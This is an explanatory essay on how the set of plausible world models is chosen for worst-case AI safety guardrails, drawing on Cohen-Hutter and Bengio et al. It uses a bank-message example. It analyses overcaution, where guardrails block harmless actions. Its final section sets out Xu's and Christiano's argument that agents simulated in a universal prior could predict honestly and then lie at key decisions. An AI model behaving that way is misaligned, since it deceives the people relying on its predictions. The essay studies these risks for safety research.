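# Who defines the set of plausible world models for a worst-case safety rule

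## What a worst-case safety rule is and why its set of models matters

A worst-case safety rule is a test that an action must pass before an AI system may carry it out. The test uses a prohibition, such as a ban on deceiving users, and a set of world models, which are competing accounts of how the world works. Each model gives its own estimate of the chance that the action would break the prohibition, and the system may act only if every estimate is below a fixed limit. AI safety researchers have proposed such rules because nobody knows which model is correct, and a system that relied on a single wrong one could do great harm. Somebody or something still has to decide which models belong in the set, and a model left out has no effect on the result, however accurate it is.

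### World models, priors and posteriors

A world model is a hypothesis about what an agent will observe after each action. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines it as a function that takes the entire history of actions and observations so far, together with the next action, and returns a probability distribution over the next observation and the next reward. The reward is a number that the agent tries to accumulate. Because the function takes the whole history as input, a world model can describe a world that behaves one way for ten thousand steps and another way afterwards, or one in which a certain action causes something that has never happened before.

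*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "theory" for much the same object. Each theory is assigned a probability of harm. Harm is a yes-or-no event that someone specifies beforehand, possibly in ordinary language. The theories also include any ambiguity in that specification. One theory may count a true but misleading sentence as deception while another does not, so choosing among theories can also settle what the prohibition means.

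The model class contains all the world models that a system can consider. It may have three members or infinitely many. If no model in the class describes a danger, the system cannot come to expect that danger, whatever it observes.

Every model in the class has a weight before any data arrive. This is its prior, and the priors add up to 1. Once there are observations, Bayes' rule gives each model a new weight, the posterior:

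> posterior of *m* ∝ prior of *m* × probability that *m* gave to the observations, given the actions taken

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; a final rescaling makes the posteriors add up to 1. A model with a prior of zero therefore always has a posterior of zero. If two models have assigned the same probability to every observation so far, the ratio of their posteriors equals the ratio of their priors, however many observations there are. This second fact causes much of the difficulty with worst-case rules.

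The plausible set is the part of the model class over which the rule takes its worst case.

### The rule, and a message that may deceive

Write *S* for the plausible set, *h* for the history, *a* for the proposed action and *L* for the limit. The worst-case rule is then:

> allow *a* only if the maximum, over all *m* in *S*, of P(violation | *m*, *h*, *a*) is below *L*

The obvious alternative is to average over the models, giving each one as much influence as its posterior:

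> allow *a* only if the sum, over all *m*, of posterior(*m*) × P(violation | *m*, *h*, *a*) is below *L*

Bengio and colleagues study both as guardrails, which are separate checks that block a proposed action when its estimated risk is too high. They explain the difference with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One unknown member has the correct theory. A vote gives the right answer when the majority agrees with that member about the harm, but it can approve a harmful action when the majority disagrees. Using the highest estimate on the committee avoids this problem because it can never be lower than the correct member's estimate.

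Real theories do not fit the data equally well, so a worked example needs unequal weights. Suppose a bank's AI assistant drafts this reply to a customer: "Your account has no monthly fee." The sentence is true only while the balance stays above a minimum. The bank prohibits messages that leave the reader with a false belief, and it sets the limit at a 0.05 chance that a message will do this. The assistant has three world models of how customers read such sentences.

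- In the first, nearly everyone knows about the minimum or looks it up. The message has a 0.01 chance of deceiving, and the model has a posterior of 0.90.
- In the second, readers are a little more careless. The chance is 0.02 and the posterior 0.08.
- In the third, readers take the sentence as unconditional. The chance is 0.90 and the posterior 0.02.

These posteriors could arise if the three models had equal priors and a file of past correspondence was 45 times as probable under the first model as under the third, and 4 times as probable under the second as under the third. The average risk is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.0286.

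| Rule | Figure compared with the limit of 0.05 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all three models | 0.0286 | allow |
| Worst case over all three models | 0.90 | block |
| Worst case over models with a posterior of at least 0.05 | 0.02 | allow |

The last two rows use the same rule, limit, data and message, and differ only in whether the plausible set includes the third model.

### Averaging against the worst case

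There is a reasonable argument for averaging. If the posteriors are sound, the chance that this message is deceptive is 0.0286, given everything the assistant knows. Blocking it would then deny the customer a useful answer because of a model that is probably false.

The case for using the average weakens when the assistant acts many times. If the bank sends the sentence to 1,000 customers, the average predicts about 29 deceived readers, but the three models predict 10, 20 and 900. The same model is true for every customer, so the errors do not even out over many messages, and the bank is accepting a 2 per cent chance of misleading nearly every customer. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the violation is. It may be acceptable for a misunderstood bank fee, but if the violation would be an irreversible catastrophe, the average risk can look low even when one plausible model predicts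 that catastrophe.

The worst-case rule also has a weakness. Unlike the average, it ignores the posteriors of models within the plausible set, and its result can change abruptly when a model enters or leaves the set. If the third model's posterior rises from 0.049 to 0.051, the average risk rises by less than 0.002, but the worst case over models above the 0.05 cutoff jumps from 0.02 to 0.90. A small dispute about the evidence or where to put the cutoff can therefore decide the verdict.

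A worst-case rule can be less cautious than an average if its set of models is trimmed too narrowly. If the posteriors had been 0.88, 0.072 and 0.048, the average would have been 0.053, which would have blocked the message. The worst-case rule with a cut at 0.05 would have dropped the third model and allowed the message.

Not all recent designs use a worst-case rule. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base their guardrail on a single posterior probability of a harmful event specified by the designers. The system withholds an answer if giving it would raise the probability of harm by more than a set amount compared with staying silent. This comparison does not require separating plausible models from implausible ones. Still, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior can be wrong because of a bad prior, too little data,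 or a model class that does not fit the world. Averaging over models makes the boundary less abrupt, but someone must still choose the models and their starting weights.

### What the set has to contain

A worst-case rule uses the highest chance of a violation that any model in the plausible set assigns to an action. If the true world model is in the set, this maximum cannot be lower than the true chance. The same is true if the true model is missing but another model in the set assigns the action at least as high a chance of a violation. In either case, the set has coverage for that action. Without coverage, this guarantee does not hold.

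If the third model in the bank example is true, the set trimmed at 0.05 lacks coverage because it excludes that model. The rule then gives a worst case of 0.02, but nine in ten readers are deceived.

The same dependence appears in robust Markov decision processes, a branch of operations research. They model step-by-step decisions in which the planner does not know the exact probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and so prepares for the worst probabilities within an "uncertainty set". An exercise in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) considers a planner who builds this set from random observations. The resulting policy achieves its worst-case return over the set with a probability at least as large as the probability that the set contains the true transition probabilities. A method that captures the true probabilities 95 times in 100 therefore supports a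 95 per cent guarantee. The policy may succeed more often by luck, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The set of plausible models can include the true model only if the true model is in the model class. Cohen and Hutter assume that it is, with a prior probability above zero, and the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues makes the same assumption for its guarantees. This assumption, usually called realizability, is a strong one for a system that acts in the open world, where the true model would have to describe everything that affects the outcome.

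### Why the set cannot contain everything

If the plausible set included every conceivable model, coverage would be certain, but the rule would block every action, because for any action some model in the set would predict a violation.

Such models are easy to build, as a construction in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof shows. It starts with the true world model and any event that has never happened. A copy of the model matches the original exactly until the event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. Before the event, both models assign the same probability to every observation, so the ratio of the copy's posterior to the true model's stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however much data is gathered.

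For the bank, a fourth model could agree with the first about all past correspondence but predict that the next message will certainly deceive. If its prior is a thousandth of the first model's, its posterior will still be a thousandth of the first model's when the assistant drafts the message. The bank could refute it by sending the message and finding that the customer understood. But a fifth model, which predicts that the deception comes one message later, would then fit all past correspondence and predict that the next message will deceive. Other models predict that silence will mislead the customer, or that passing the question to a colleague will. If all of these models are in the plausible set, the worst-case probability of deception is 1 for every option, so the rule permits none of them, which is the simplest form of the paralysis problem.

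Designers cannot throw out all such models as absurd, because the safety result of Cohen and Hutter relies on them. Their agent picks the course of action with the best worst-case reward, rather than applying a limit to each action. As long as the plausible set includes a model that predicts zero reward after some catastrophe, causing that catastrophe has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent prefers any course with a positive worst-case value. The model that prevents a real disaster and the model that blocks a harmless letter are built the same way, and before either event both can fit the record perfectly, so only their prior weight, or a judgement from outside the data, separates them.

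In Cohen and Hutter's design, when every available course of action has a worst-case value of zero, the agent lets a mentor choose. The mentor is a trusted human or an already safe policy. To ensure that this happens only finitely often, they assume that the true rewards always stay above some fixed positive number. Four years later, Bengio and colleagues listed overcaution first among their open problems. They observed that some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still predict harm from harmless actions, and they too suggested a mentor as a plausible remedy.

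Ordinary robust planning can also be overcautious, though less extremely. Russel and Petrik (2018), in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, criticize existing methods for constructing sets whose solutions are too conservative to be practical. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019) traces the trade-off between robustness and average performance mainly to the choice of set, and says the set's shape often matters more than its size. With the bank's models, for example, a set made of the first and second allows the message, but a set made of the first and third, which is the same size, blocks it.

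### Who could draw the boundary

The plausible set must include more than one model but not every model, so someone or something must set its boundary. Later sections test each of the five candidates for that role.

The designer who picks a threshold is the most visible of those who define the set. The cutoff of 0.05 was one such choice. Published proposals use more refined rules. A cumulative rule admits the most probable models until their total posterior passes a chosen fraction, while a ratio rule compares each model's posterior with the total for itself and all models ranked above it.

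Whoever sets the prior can have the same effect less noticeably. If the third model had been given three times the prior of each of the others, the same correspondence would have left it with a posterior of 0.058. It would have cleared the cut, and the worst-case rule would have blocked the message. The guarantees in Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* assume a "sufficiently broad prior", so somebody has to judge how broad is sufficient.

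When experts write the models by hand, they decide what the set contains. If none of the bank's experts had thought of readers who take the sentence as unconditional, the third model would not exist, so no threshold could include it.

The data also affect which models are in the set. One more letter from a customer, three times as probable under the third model as under either of the others, would have raised that model's posterior from 0.02 to the same 0.058. The agent is therefore the fifth candidate, because the messages it sends help determine which letters come back. If it also proposes new hypotheses about its readers, it may have a second way to change the set of models that is supposed to restrain it.

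## What has been proved about setting the boundary by posterior probability

A designer can set the boundary by ranking the world models by posterior probability and keeping those above a cutoff. AI safety researchers have published two rules for placing the cutoff and proved that the true model will very probably stay above it if it is low enough. How low it must be depends on the true model's prior probability, and nobody knows which model is true.

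### Two ways to cut the ranking

The bank's assistant illustrates both rules. Of its first three world models (A, B and C), only C gives the message a high chance of deceiving readers, 0.90. In C, readers take "no monthly fee" as unconditional.

| Model | Posterior | Running total | Posterior divided by running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.082 |
| C | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.020 |

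The cumulative rule comes from Cohen and Hutter. The agent adds models to an empty set in decreasing order of posterior probability and stops as soon as their total posterior exceeds a number β between 0 and 1. With β = 0.95, the agent adds A and B, then stops. It adds C only if β is at least 0.98.

Bengio and colleagues use the ratio rule in their guardrail. It divides each model's posterior by the sum of that posterior and the posteriors of all models ranked above it, and keeps the model if the result is at least a threshold α. The rule keeps B but not C when α = 0.05, and keeps both when α = 0.02. The ratio always falls down the list because the posteriors never increase while their running total grows, so this rule also keeps an unbroken run of models from the top.

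*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) uses an earlier form of the ratio rule. Its models are hypotheses about how a human demonstrator picks actions, and the agent tries to act as the demonstrator would. The agent picks each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability the agent asks the demonstrator to choose.

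On the bank's list the two rules can produce the same sets. They produce different sets when the posterior is spread thinly over many models. If 1,024 models have equal posteriors, the cumulative rule with β = 0.95 keeps 973 of them. The ratio rule with α = 0.05 keeps only 20, because the twentieth model has exactly a twentieth of the running total and the next has less. Which 20 it keeps depends on how the designers break ties. The ratio rule never keeps more than 1/α models, because the lowest-ranked model it keeps has at least a fraction α of the set's total posterior, and every other model in the set has at least as much as that one.

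β = 0.95 can be read as a 95 per cent chance that the set contains the true model if the true model is itself a random draw from the prior, but that is a strange thing to assume about the world. Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*, warn against this reading of Bayesian sets in general. In the example, β = 0.95 leaves out 51 of the 1,024 models before any data arrive, and if one of those 51 is true, the initial set has no chance of containing it.

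The proofs only have to show that the true model's posterior stays above a floor, which is enough to keep it in the set. Any model with a posterior of at least α passes the ratio rule, because the running total cannot exceed 1. Any model with a posterior above 1 − β passes the cumulative rule, because otherwise the posteriors would add up to more than 1.

### Why the posterior of the true model rarely falls far

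Misleading data can lower the posterior of the true model. For instance, a run of unusually trusting customers would favor C even if A were correct. The question is how far the true model's posterior can fall.

Bengio and colleagues track *W*, the inverse of the true model's posterior probability. *W* is large when the true model looks implausible given the observations so far. They show that the expected value of *W* after the next observation is never higher than its present value, which makes *W* a supermartingale.

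The calculation takes one line. Let *p* be the present posterior of the true model, *T(z)* the probability it gives to the next observation *z*, and *M(z)* the average probability that all the models give to *z*, weighted by their posteriors. Bayes' rule turns *p* into *p* × *T(z)* / *M(z)*, so *W* becomes *M(z)* / (*p* × *T(z)*). Because the true model generates the data, *z* occurs with probability *T(z)*, and summing over every *z* that the true model allows gives:

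> expected new *W* = sum of *T(z)* × *M(z)* / (*p* × *T(z)*) = (1/*p*) × sum of *M(z)* ≤ 1/*p*

The factor *T(z)* cancels, and the probabilities *M(z)* cannot add up to more than 1.

For example, suppose the true model gives a 0.2 chance that the next letter contains a complaint, its only rival gives 0.6, and each has a posterior of 0.5, so *W* is 2. A complaint lowers the true model's posterior to 0.25 and raises *W* to 4. A letter without a complaint raises the posterior to two thirds and lowers *W* to 1.5. The expected value of *W* after the letter is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1.5, or 2, the same as before.

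Ville's inequality, published by Jean Ville in 1939, then limits the chance that *W* ever climbs high. If a supermartingale is never negative, the chance that it ever reaches *c* times its starting value is at most 1/*c*. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price. If *W* were the price of a share, nobody could expect to profit by holding it, so the chance of the price ever reaching twenty times its starting value could be at most one in twenty. Otherwise, an investor could expect a profit by buying at the start and selling if the price reached that level.

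The starting value of *W* is 1 divided by the prior. Setting *c* = 1/δ gives Proposition 4.2 of Bengio and colleagues:

> with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true model never falls below δ × its prior

Here "never" means at no point in the whole run. This matters because a guardrail may check thousands of actions, and a separate 5 per cent chance of failure at each check would soon make the guarantee worthless. The observations can also depend on one another in any way. Cohen and Hutter used the same argument in 2020, with a closely related inequality, and noted that it holds whatever policy picks the agent's actions. The one strong assumption is realizability, which means that the prior gives the truth a probability above zero. If that probability were zero, *W* would start at infinity and the inequality would provide no useful bound.

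Bengio and colleagues use two models to show that no better bound holds in general. The true model gives a particular first observation a probability of δ, and its rival gives it a probability of 1. From then on, both predict fair coin tosses. If that first observation occurs, which has probability δ, the true model's posterior drops immediately and later observations cannot raise it. If δ is 0.05 and the true model's prior is 0.01, its posterior drops to about 0.000505, just above the theorem's floor of 0.0005.

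### From the floor to a bound on the risk

If α is less than δ times the prior of the true model, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's posterior stays at or above α for the whole run, so the true model is always in the ratio rule's set (Proposition 4.4). The set then has coverage, so its highest risk estimate is an upper bound on the true risk (Proposition 4.5).

By the same reasoning, 1 − β must be below δ times the prior of the true model for the cumulative rule. For 1,024 equally likely models and δ = 0.05, β would have to be above 0.99995. The failure probability in Cohen and Hutter's theorem about unprecedented events also has the prior of the true model in its denominator.

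In the bank example the three models had equal priors, so the true model's prior is one third whichever it is. With δ = 0.05, α must be below about 0.0167. C has a quotient of 0.020 and stays in the set, so the worst case is 0.90 and the guardrail blocks the message. The larger α of 0.05 allows the message, but the theorem supports that choice only if δ is above 0.15, which means the guarantee can fail in more than 15 runs out of 100.

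The bound applies only to the chance that a single action causes a violation, given the history so far. If the threshold is 0.05 and the agent takes 25 actions that each only just pass, the chance of at least one violation can be as high as 0.72. Also, a δ of 0.05 can mean a 5 per cent chance that the guardrail is unsound for as long as the system runs, rather than a 5 per cent rate of occasional errors. This happens in the two-model case above, where the true model's posterior probability falls at the first observation and stays low.

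### Bounds that need no cutoff

Proposition 4.3 of Bengio and colleagues gives an upper bound on the true risk without using a plausible set. To compute the bound, one multiplies each model's posterior by its estimate of the risk, takes the largest product, and divides it by δ times the true model's prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is never below the true risk, because the true model's posterior is then at least δ times its prior and the largest product is at least as large as the true model's product.

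The resulting bound can be too high to be useful. For the bank's message, the products are 0.009 for A, 0.0016 for B and 0.018 for C. Dividing 0.018 by 0.05 × 1/3 gives a bound of 1.08, which adds no information because the risk can't exceed 1. With 1,024 equally likely models, the same product would give a bound of about 369. Bengio and colleagues call this the weak bound for that reason and prefer the ratio rule, though they concede that the ratio rule's set is much harder to approximate by computer than the posterior alone.

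Their result for independent, identically distributed data looks more attractive. Such data all come from the same fixed distribution, and no observation affects another, as when a clerk pulls letters at random from a file and puts each one back. The posterior of the true model then tends to 1 as the data accumulate. By Proposition 3.3, after some finite number of observations, the model with the largest product of posterior and risk estimate never understates the true risk. By then the true model has the highest posterior, so another model can have a larger product only if its risk estimate is higher. If the true model has a posterior of 0.6 and estimates the risk at 0.1, its product is 0.06. A model with a posterior of 0.3 has a larger product only if its estimate is above 0.2.

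The proposition does not involve α or δ, and it requires only that the true model's prior be above zero. But it does not give the number of observations needed. Bengio and colleagues note that the logarithm of the ratio between the true model's posterior and a rival's grows, on average, by a fixed amount per observation, which depends on how much the two models' predictions differ. If the true model starts with a millionth of the rival's prior and each observation adds 0.01 to the logarithm, their posteriors become equal after about 1,400 observations. The prior still matters because it affects how many observations are needed, and a designer who does not know the true model cannot calculate that number.

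The assumptions also exclude the hardest cases. They require every observation to follow one fixed distribution, so no model can match the truth for ten thousand steps and then predict disaster. They require that no two models give the same distribution over observations, which rules out a pair that agree about everything observable but disagree about harm. An agent's actions change what it observes next, which conflicts with the assumption that the data are independent. Bengio and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic and prefer the more cautious result for safety-critical decisions.

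### How low the threshold has to go

| Model class | Prior of the true model | δ | α must be below about |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's three models, equal priors | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.017 |
| 1,024 models, equal priors | 1/1,024 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Programs, the true one 20 bits long | 2⁻²⁰ | 0.01 | 0.00000001 |
| Programs, the true one 1,000 bits long | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.01 | 10⁻³⁰³ |

The last two rows use a prior that Cohen and colleagues offer as an example, in which every model is a computer program and each extra bit of length halves its weight. A 1,000-bit program is 125 bytes, less than a short paragraph of text, and a program that described the world well enough to predict harm would surely be longer. The theorem still holds for such a class, but its threshold is so small that the set would include almost any model that fits the data.

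The theorem applies to exact posteriors, but Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate them with neural networks, and they list the effect of approximation errors among their open problems. With a threshold as low as the one in the third row, the estimates would have to be accurate even for models that hold a hundred-millionth of the total weight.

Cohen and colleagues ran a toy case in which they could choose α safely because they had built the model class themselves. Their agent learned to pick restaurants for a travel agency's three fussy clients by imitating a human, and the class contained about half a million models of that human. They set α to 10⁻¹⁴. If the models had equal priors, the chance that the true model would ever be dropped from the set was at most about five in a billion. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the agent asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client ever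 left.

So a tiny α did not paralyse the agent in this small world, which could not have been predicted from the theory. Cohen and colleagues' upper bound on how often the agent asks for help has α³ in the denominator, so dividing α by ten makes the bound a thousand times larger. In the toy case the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ requests, although the run could contain at most 32,768. They call the dependence on α unfortunate and do not know whether it can be improved.

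### The prior of an unknown model

To apply the theorem, a designer must choose α below δ times the prior of the true model. The designer can look up the prior of every model in the class but cannot tell which model is true. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior and admit that estimating this prior is "something we cannot offer general guidance on".

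A lower bound on this prior would be enough. If a class has 1,024 models with equal priors and includes the true model, the bound is 1/1,024 and the threshold in the table is safe. If the models are programs, a designer can assume a maximum length in bits for the true one. In both cases, the threshold follows from someone's earlier decision about the number of models or their priors.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, avoid this problem in theory by keeping a model as long as its posterior is above δ times its own prior. Ville's inequality then implies that the true model stays in the set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ, and nobody has to know its prior. Kirschner and colleagues show that the method works for dependent data, again assuming realizability. For a finite class of *N* models, they also describe a test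 that needs no priors, which keeps a model if it assigned the data at least δ/*N* times the probability that the best-fitting model did. With 1,024 models and δ = 0.05, δ/*N* is 1/20,480.

This guarantee holds even under a bad prior, but the set gets larger. A model passes the test of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas if the probability it gives the data is at least δ times the average across models, weighted by the prior. When the prior favours models that fit badly, this average is low, so more models pass. *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) reports that, when learning an unknown function, the set also stays valid under a wrong prior and grows as the prior gets worse.

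Comparing each model with its own prior creates a serious problem for a worst-case rule, because a tiny prior doesn't exclude a model. The bank's fourth model, D, has fitted all past correspondence exactly as well as A, but it has a thousandth of A's prior and predicts that the next message will certainly deceive. The test therefore keeps D whenever it keeps A, and would do so even if that fraction were a billionth. If the set also contains D's counterparts for staying silent and for passing the question on, the assistant is paralysed again, as it is when the set contains all models.

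The ratio rule with α = 0.016 excludes D, whose posterior of about 0.0009 is far too small to qualify. The theorem supports this exclusion as long as the true model is A, B or C, each of which has a prior of about one third. If the designer also wants the guarantee to hold when D is true, α must be below about 0.000017, but then the rule includes D, and D blocks the message. The choice of α therefore determines how low a model's prior can be for the guarantee to still hold if that model is true.

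### Observation before deployment

In reply, Cohen and Hutter suggest letting a mentor choose the agent's first *N* actions while the agent only watches and updates. The resulting posterior then serves as the prior in the theorem, and they expect its weight on the true model could become quite large in practice. If that weight rose from 2⁻²⁰ to one half, α could rise from 0.00000001 to just under 0.005 at δ = 0.01.

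How well this works depends on how the models disagree, and Cohen and colleagues describe both extremes. In the good case, half of the remaining models confidently predict one thing and half another, so each observation nearly doubles the posterior of the true model. Twenty such observations would single it out from a million equally likely models. In the bad case, almost all models agree with the true model at every step, and each observation rules out only one. Starting from 1,024 equally likely models, 500 observations would then raise the true model's posterior only from 0.00098 to 0.0019.

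The reply is convincing for ordinary ignorance, such as not knowing what customers usually know about fees. It is much weaker for dangers that have not occurred yet, which are the kind people want a worst-case rule to handle. Suppose some untried action would trigger a catastrophe. Suppose also that a rival model leaves out the catastrophe, otherwise makes the same predictions as the true model, and has a thousand times its prior. A careful mentor never takes that action, so both models fit the mentor's record equally well, and the posterior of the true model stays below 0.001 however long the mentor stays in charge.

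Designers also cannot check whether the waiting period has worked. Even if one model has a posterior of 0.9 afterward, it may not be the true one, because the theorem guarantees only that the true model's posterior has probably not fallen below δ times its original prior.

### The missing upper bound

These results all limit how far the worst-case risk can fall below the true risk, but not how far it can exceed it. Lowering α can only add models to the set, so it cannot reduce the worst-case risk and may increase it. Bengio and colleagues found in a bandit experiment that a guardrail with a very small α rejected almost every action, and they leave open how to limit this overcaution.

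Cohen and Hutter give a partial answer for the cumulative rule by proving that, with probability 1, all the models in its set eventually agree with the true model about what will happen next. A model that keeps predicting a disaster that doesn't happen loses its weight. Other models may predict the disaster at a later date, but because the priors add up to 1, the total weight of such models that still fit the data shrinks towards zero.

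The proof gives no date by which this will happen, and it covers only the consequences of actions the agent actually takes. If the bank's guardrail always blocks the sentence about the monthly fee, no customer ever reads it, and two models that differ only about that sentence can disagree forever.

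## What has been proved and argued about the prior and the model class

A threshold can only select from world models that somebody has already listed and assigned prior probabilities. It therefore cannot account for a danger that the list omits, and it is of little use when the prior gives a listed danger far too little weight.

### What a threshold cannot restore

The bank's experts might never think of model C, in which customers take "no monthly fee" as unconditional, or they might give it a prior of zero. In either case, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.0000001 lets in more of their other models but not C.

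Evidence can still make a model with a very small prior plausible. If C started with a trillionth of A's prior and every new letter were three times as probable under C as under A, C would overtake A after 26 letters. But no letter can raise a model relative to A if the two make the same predictions until the day of a disaster. A threshold low enough to include that model would also include equally improbable models that predict disaster from something harmless. A designer who wants only the useful warning has to give that model a higher prior.

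### The copy that predicts zero reward

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result, Theorem 11, depends on a single unlikely model. It concerns an event *E* that has never happened in the agent's history, such as a message that costs a customer her savings. If β, the cutoff in the cumulative rule, is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause *E*. Nobody has to describe *E* to the agent or even be able to recognize it.

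Let μ be the true world model and *w*(μ) its prior. The proof uses the copy of μ that predicts zero reward forever once *E* happens, and *c_E* is that copy's prior divided by *w*(μ).

1. Until *E* happens, the copy and μ give every observation the same probability, so the copy's posterior stays at *c_E* times the posterior of μ.
2. The posterior of μ probably never falls far below *w*(μ), by the same kind of inequality that supports the threshold rules.
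3. The copy's posterior therefore has a floor too, and a high enough β keeps the copy in the plausible set.
4. With the copy in the set, any plan that would cause *E* at once has a worst-case value of zero. The agent takes a plan with a positive worst case, or lets the mentor choose if there is none.

The resulting bound is:

> probability that the agent ever causes *E* for the first time ≤ (1 − β) / (*c_E* × *w*(μ))

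Suppose *w*(μ) is 0.01, *c_E* is 0.001, and the designers accept a 1 per cent chance of failure. Then 1 − β can be at most 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, so β must be at least 0.9999999. With β = 0.95, the formula gives a bound of 5,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

The copy also has to be in the model class. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by using a class of all world models that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory, and by restricting *E* to events that a program can check for within related limits. A program for the copy runs μ and checks for *E* at every step, and the limits are loose enough to allow both. Another class would also work if it contained such a copy of each of its models for every event of interest, but a short list of models written by hand usually would not contain these copies. If the copy is missing, *c_E* is zero and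 no β gives a guarantee.

The theorem provides a suitable β for each event, but no single β for all events. Suppose the prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its program. The copy's program is the program for μ plus a test for *E*, so *c_E* is roughly one half raised to the length of that test in bits. In the example, β = 0.9999999 covers only events whose test takes fewer than ten bits, little more than one character of text. If the test took 100 bits, 1 − β would have to be about 8 × 10⁻³⁵. To choose β, designers must therefore judge how long a catastrophe's description would be, even if they cannot describe it.

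Choosing a broad event with a short description does not solve this problem. An event such as "a customer is misled" has probably happened already, and the theorem gives no guarantee against it happening again. A narrower event stays unprecedented for longer but tends to need a longer test, which lowers *c_E*.

A corollary concerns the event "the agent takes an action that the mentor would never take". The mentor never causes this event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never does either. This again depends on the class, since a program within the limits must be able to work out which actions the mentor would never take, and that is demanding when the mentor is human.

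### Choosing the language in which to write the models

The numbers *w*(μ) and *c_E* come from the prior. *Testing for Priors* notes that almost all Bayesians agree that degrees of belief should be probabilities and should be updated by Bayes' rule, but that neither norm determines which prior to use.

AI safety theorists often use a description-length prior, which halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its description. When the class contains all programs in some fixed language, this is the Solomonoff prior, or universal prior. It favours simple models, gives every computable model some weight, and doesn't require anyone to list the possibilities by hand.

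Somebody has to choose the language. If a model takes 30 bits more in one language than in another, its weight is smaller by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion. Suppose the bank's models A, B and C have equally long programs in one language. After the past correspondence, C has a posterior of 0.02, so the ratio rule with α = 0.016 keeps it, and the guardrail blocks the message about the fee. In another language, A and B are as short as before, but C's program is 30 bits longer because the language has no convenient way to express how people take a sentence out of context. C's posterior is now about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, and the guardrail allows the message, even though the correspondence, the threshold and the limit on risk are the same.

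Differences between real languages can be far larger. The shortest known programs for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language (Xu 2020, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*). The gap between 6 and 96 bytes is 720 bits, which changes the game's prior weight by a factor with 217 digits.

A standard defence of the universal prior is that any general-purpose language can run another's programs through an interpreter, so a program's lengths in two languages differ by at most the length of an interpreter. A predictor that starts with an awkward language therefore makes a limited amount of extra error and then catches up. This defence is fair when the goal is to predict well on average over a long time, but it is much weaker for a worst-case rule. The rule's threshold has to be below a fraction of the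 true model's prior, so extra bits in that model's program length directly lower the threshold. And if two models make the same predictions until a disaster, no data before it can correct their starting weights.

Picking a language to make dangerous programs hard to write can fail, as Xu shows with a toy example. In his language python^10, a programmer must type each letter ten times in a row or the computer deletes it. Text inside quotation marks is exempt, and Python's exec command runs quoted text as a program. The shortest way to write almost anything in python^10 is therefore to type exec with each letter repeated ten times, followed by an ordinary Python program in quotation marks. If python^10 had a safety feature that Python lacked, nearly all the programs with high weight would bypass it.

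A further problem with practical systems is that nobody writes down their prior. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes the network generalize in ways people do not endorse. A guardrail that estimates posteriors with a neural network would inherit some of this problem, whatever prior its designers specified.

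### Programs that contain agents

A universal prior gives weight to every program, including programs that simulate whole worlds. Christiano argued in 2016 that this makes the prior unsafe, and Xu later worked the argument out in detail.

When a predictor uses the universal prior to guess what a person will type next, several kinds of program can fit the data. One simulates the person and the room. Another simulates our entire universe from the beginning and picks out the keyboard. A third simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have built a simulation of ours. The universal prior depends only on a program's length, not on how long it takes to run, and a universe with simple laws may take fewer bits to specify than a single room. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes might be enough to specify a universe in which agents with goals appear. Such a universe could be a short route to a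 complicated result, as exec is in python^10.

The agents in a world model might work out that someone elsewhere is reading some feature of their world as a prediction. They would then have a reason to keep that feature accurate for a long time, because accuracy preserves their program's weight, and to falsify it when an important decision depends on it.

Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then lies need not be longer than one that only predicts well, because nobody has to write the lie into the program. The program contains the laws of a universe and its starting state, and the agents who evolve there come up with the plan to lie themselves.

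This does not yet explain why such a program would have as much weight as an honest one. Xu answers that only long programs can fit everything known at the time of an important decision. He guesses at least a million bytes, so specifying a universe with agents takes up only a small part of the total length. The agents may also care only about predictors whose language gives the agents' universe a short description, perhaps one in a million to one in a billion, and only about the one decision in a thousand that matters. This focus could gain them a factor of 10⁹ to 10¹² over spreading their effort evenly, or 30 to 40 bits, about as much as the choice of encoding changed in the bank example. These figures are Xu's rough guesses, and the strength of the argument depends heavily on them.

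He also answers several other objections. One is that agents who appear late in their universe may be unable to control the features that are simplest to read. He replies that honest programs also need complicated instructions for finding the right data. Simulating other universes takes a lot of computation, but he argues that the agents could spread it over many targets. To the objection that agents with opposed goals might cancel one another out, he responds that one especially simple universe could outweigh the rest. These answers defend the argument against the objections, but they don't show that malign programs would dominate.

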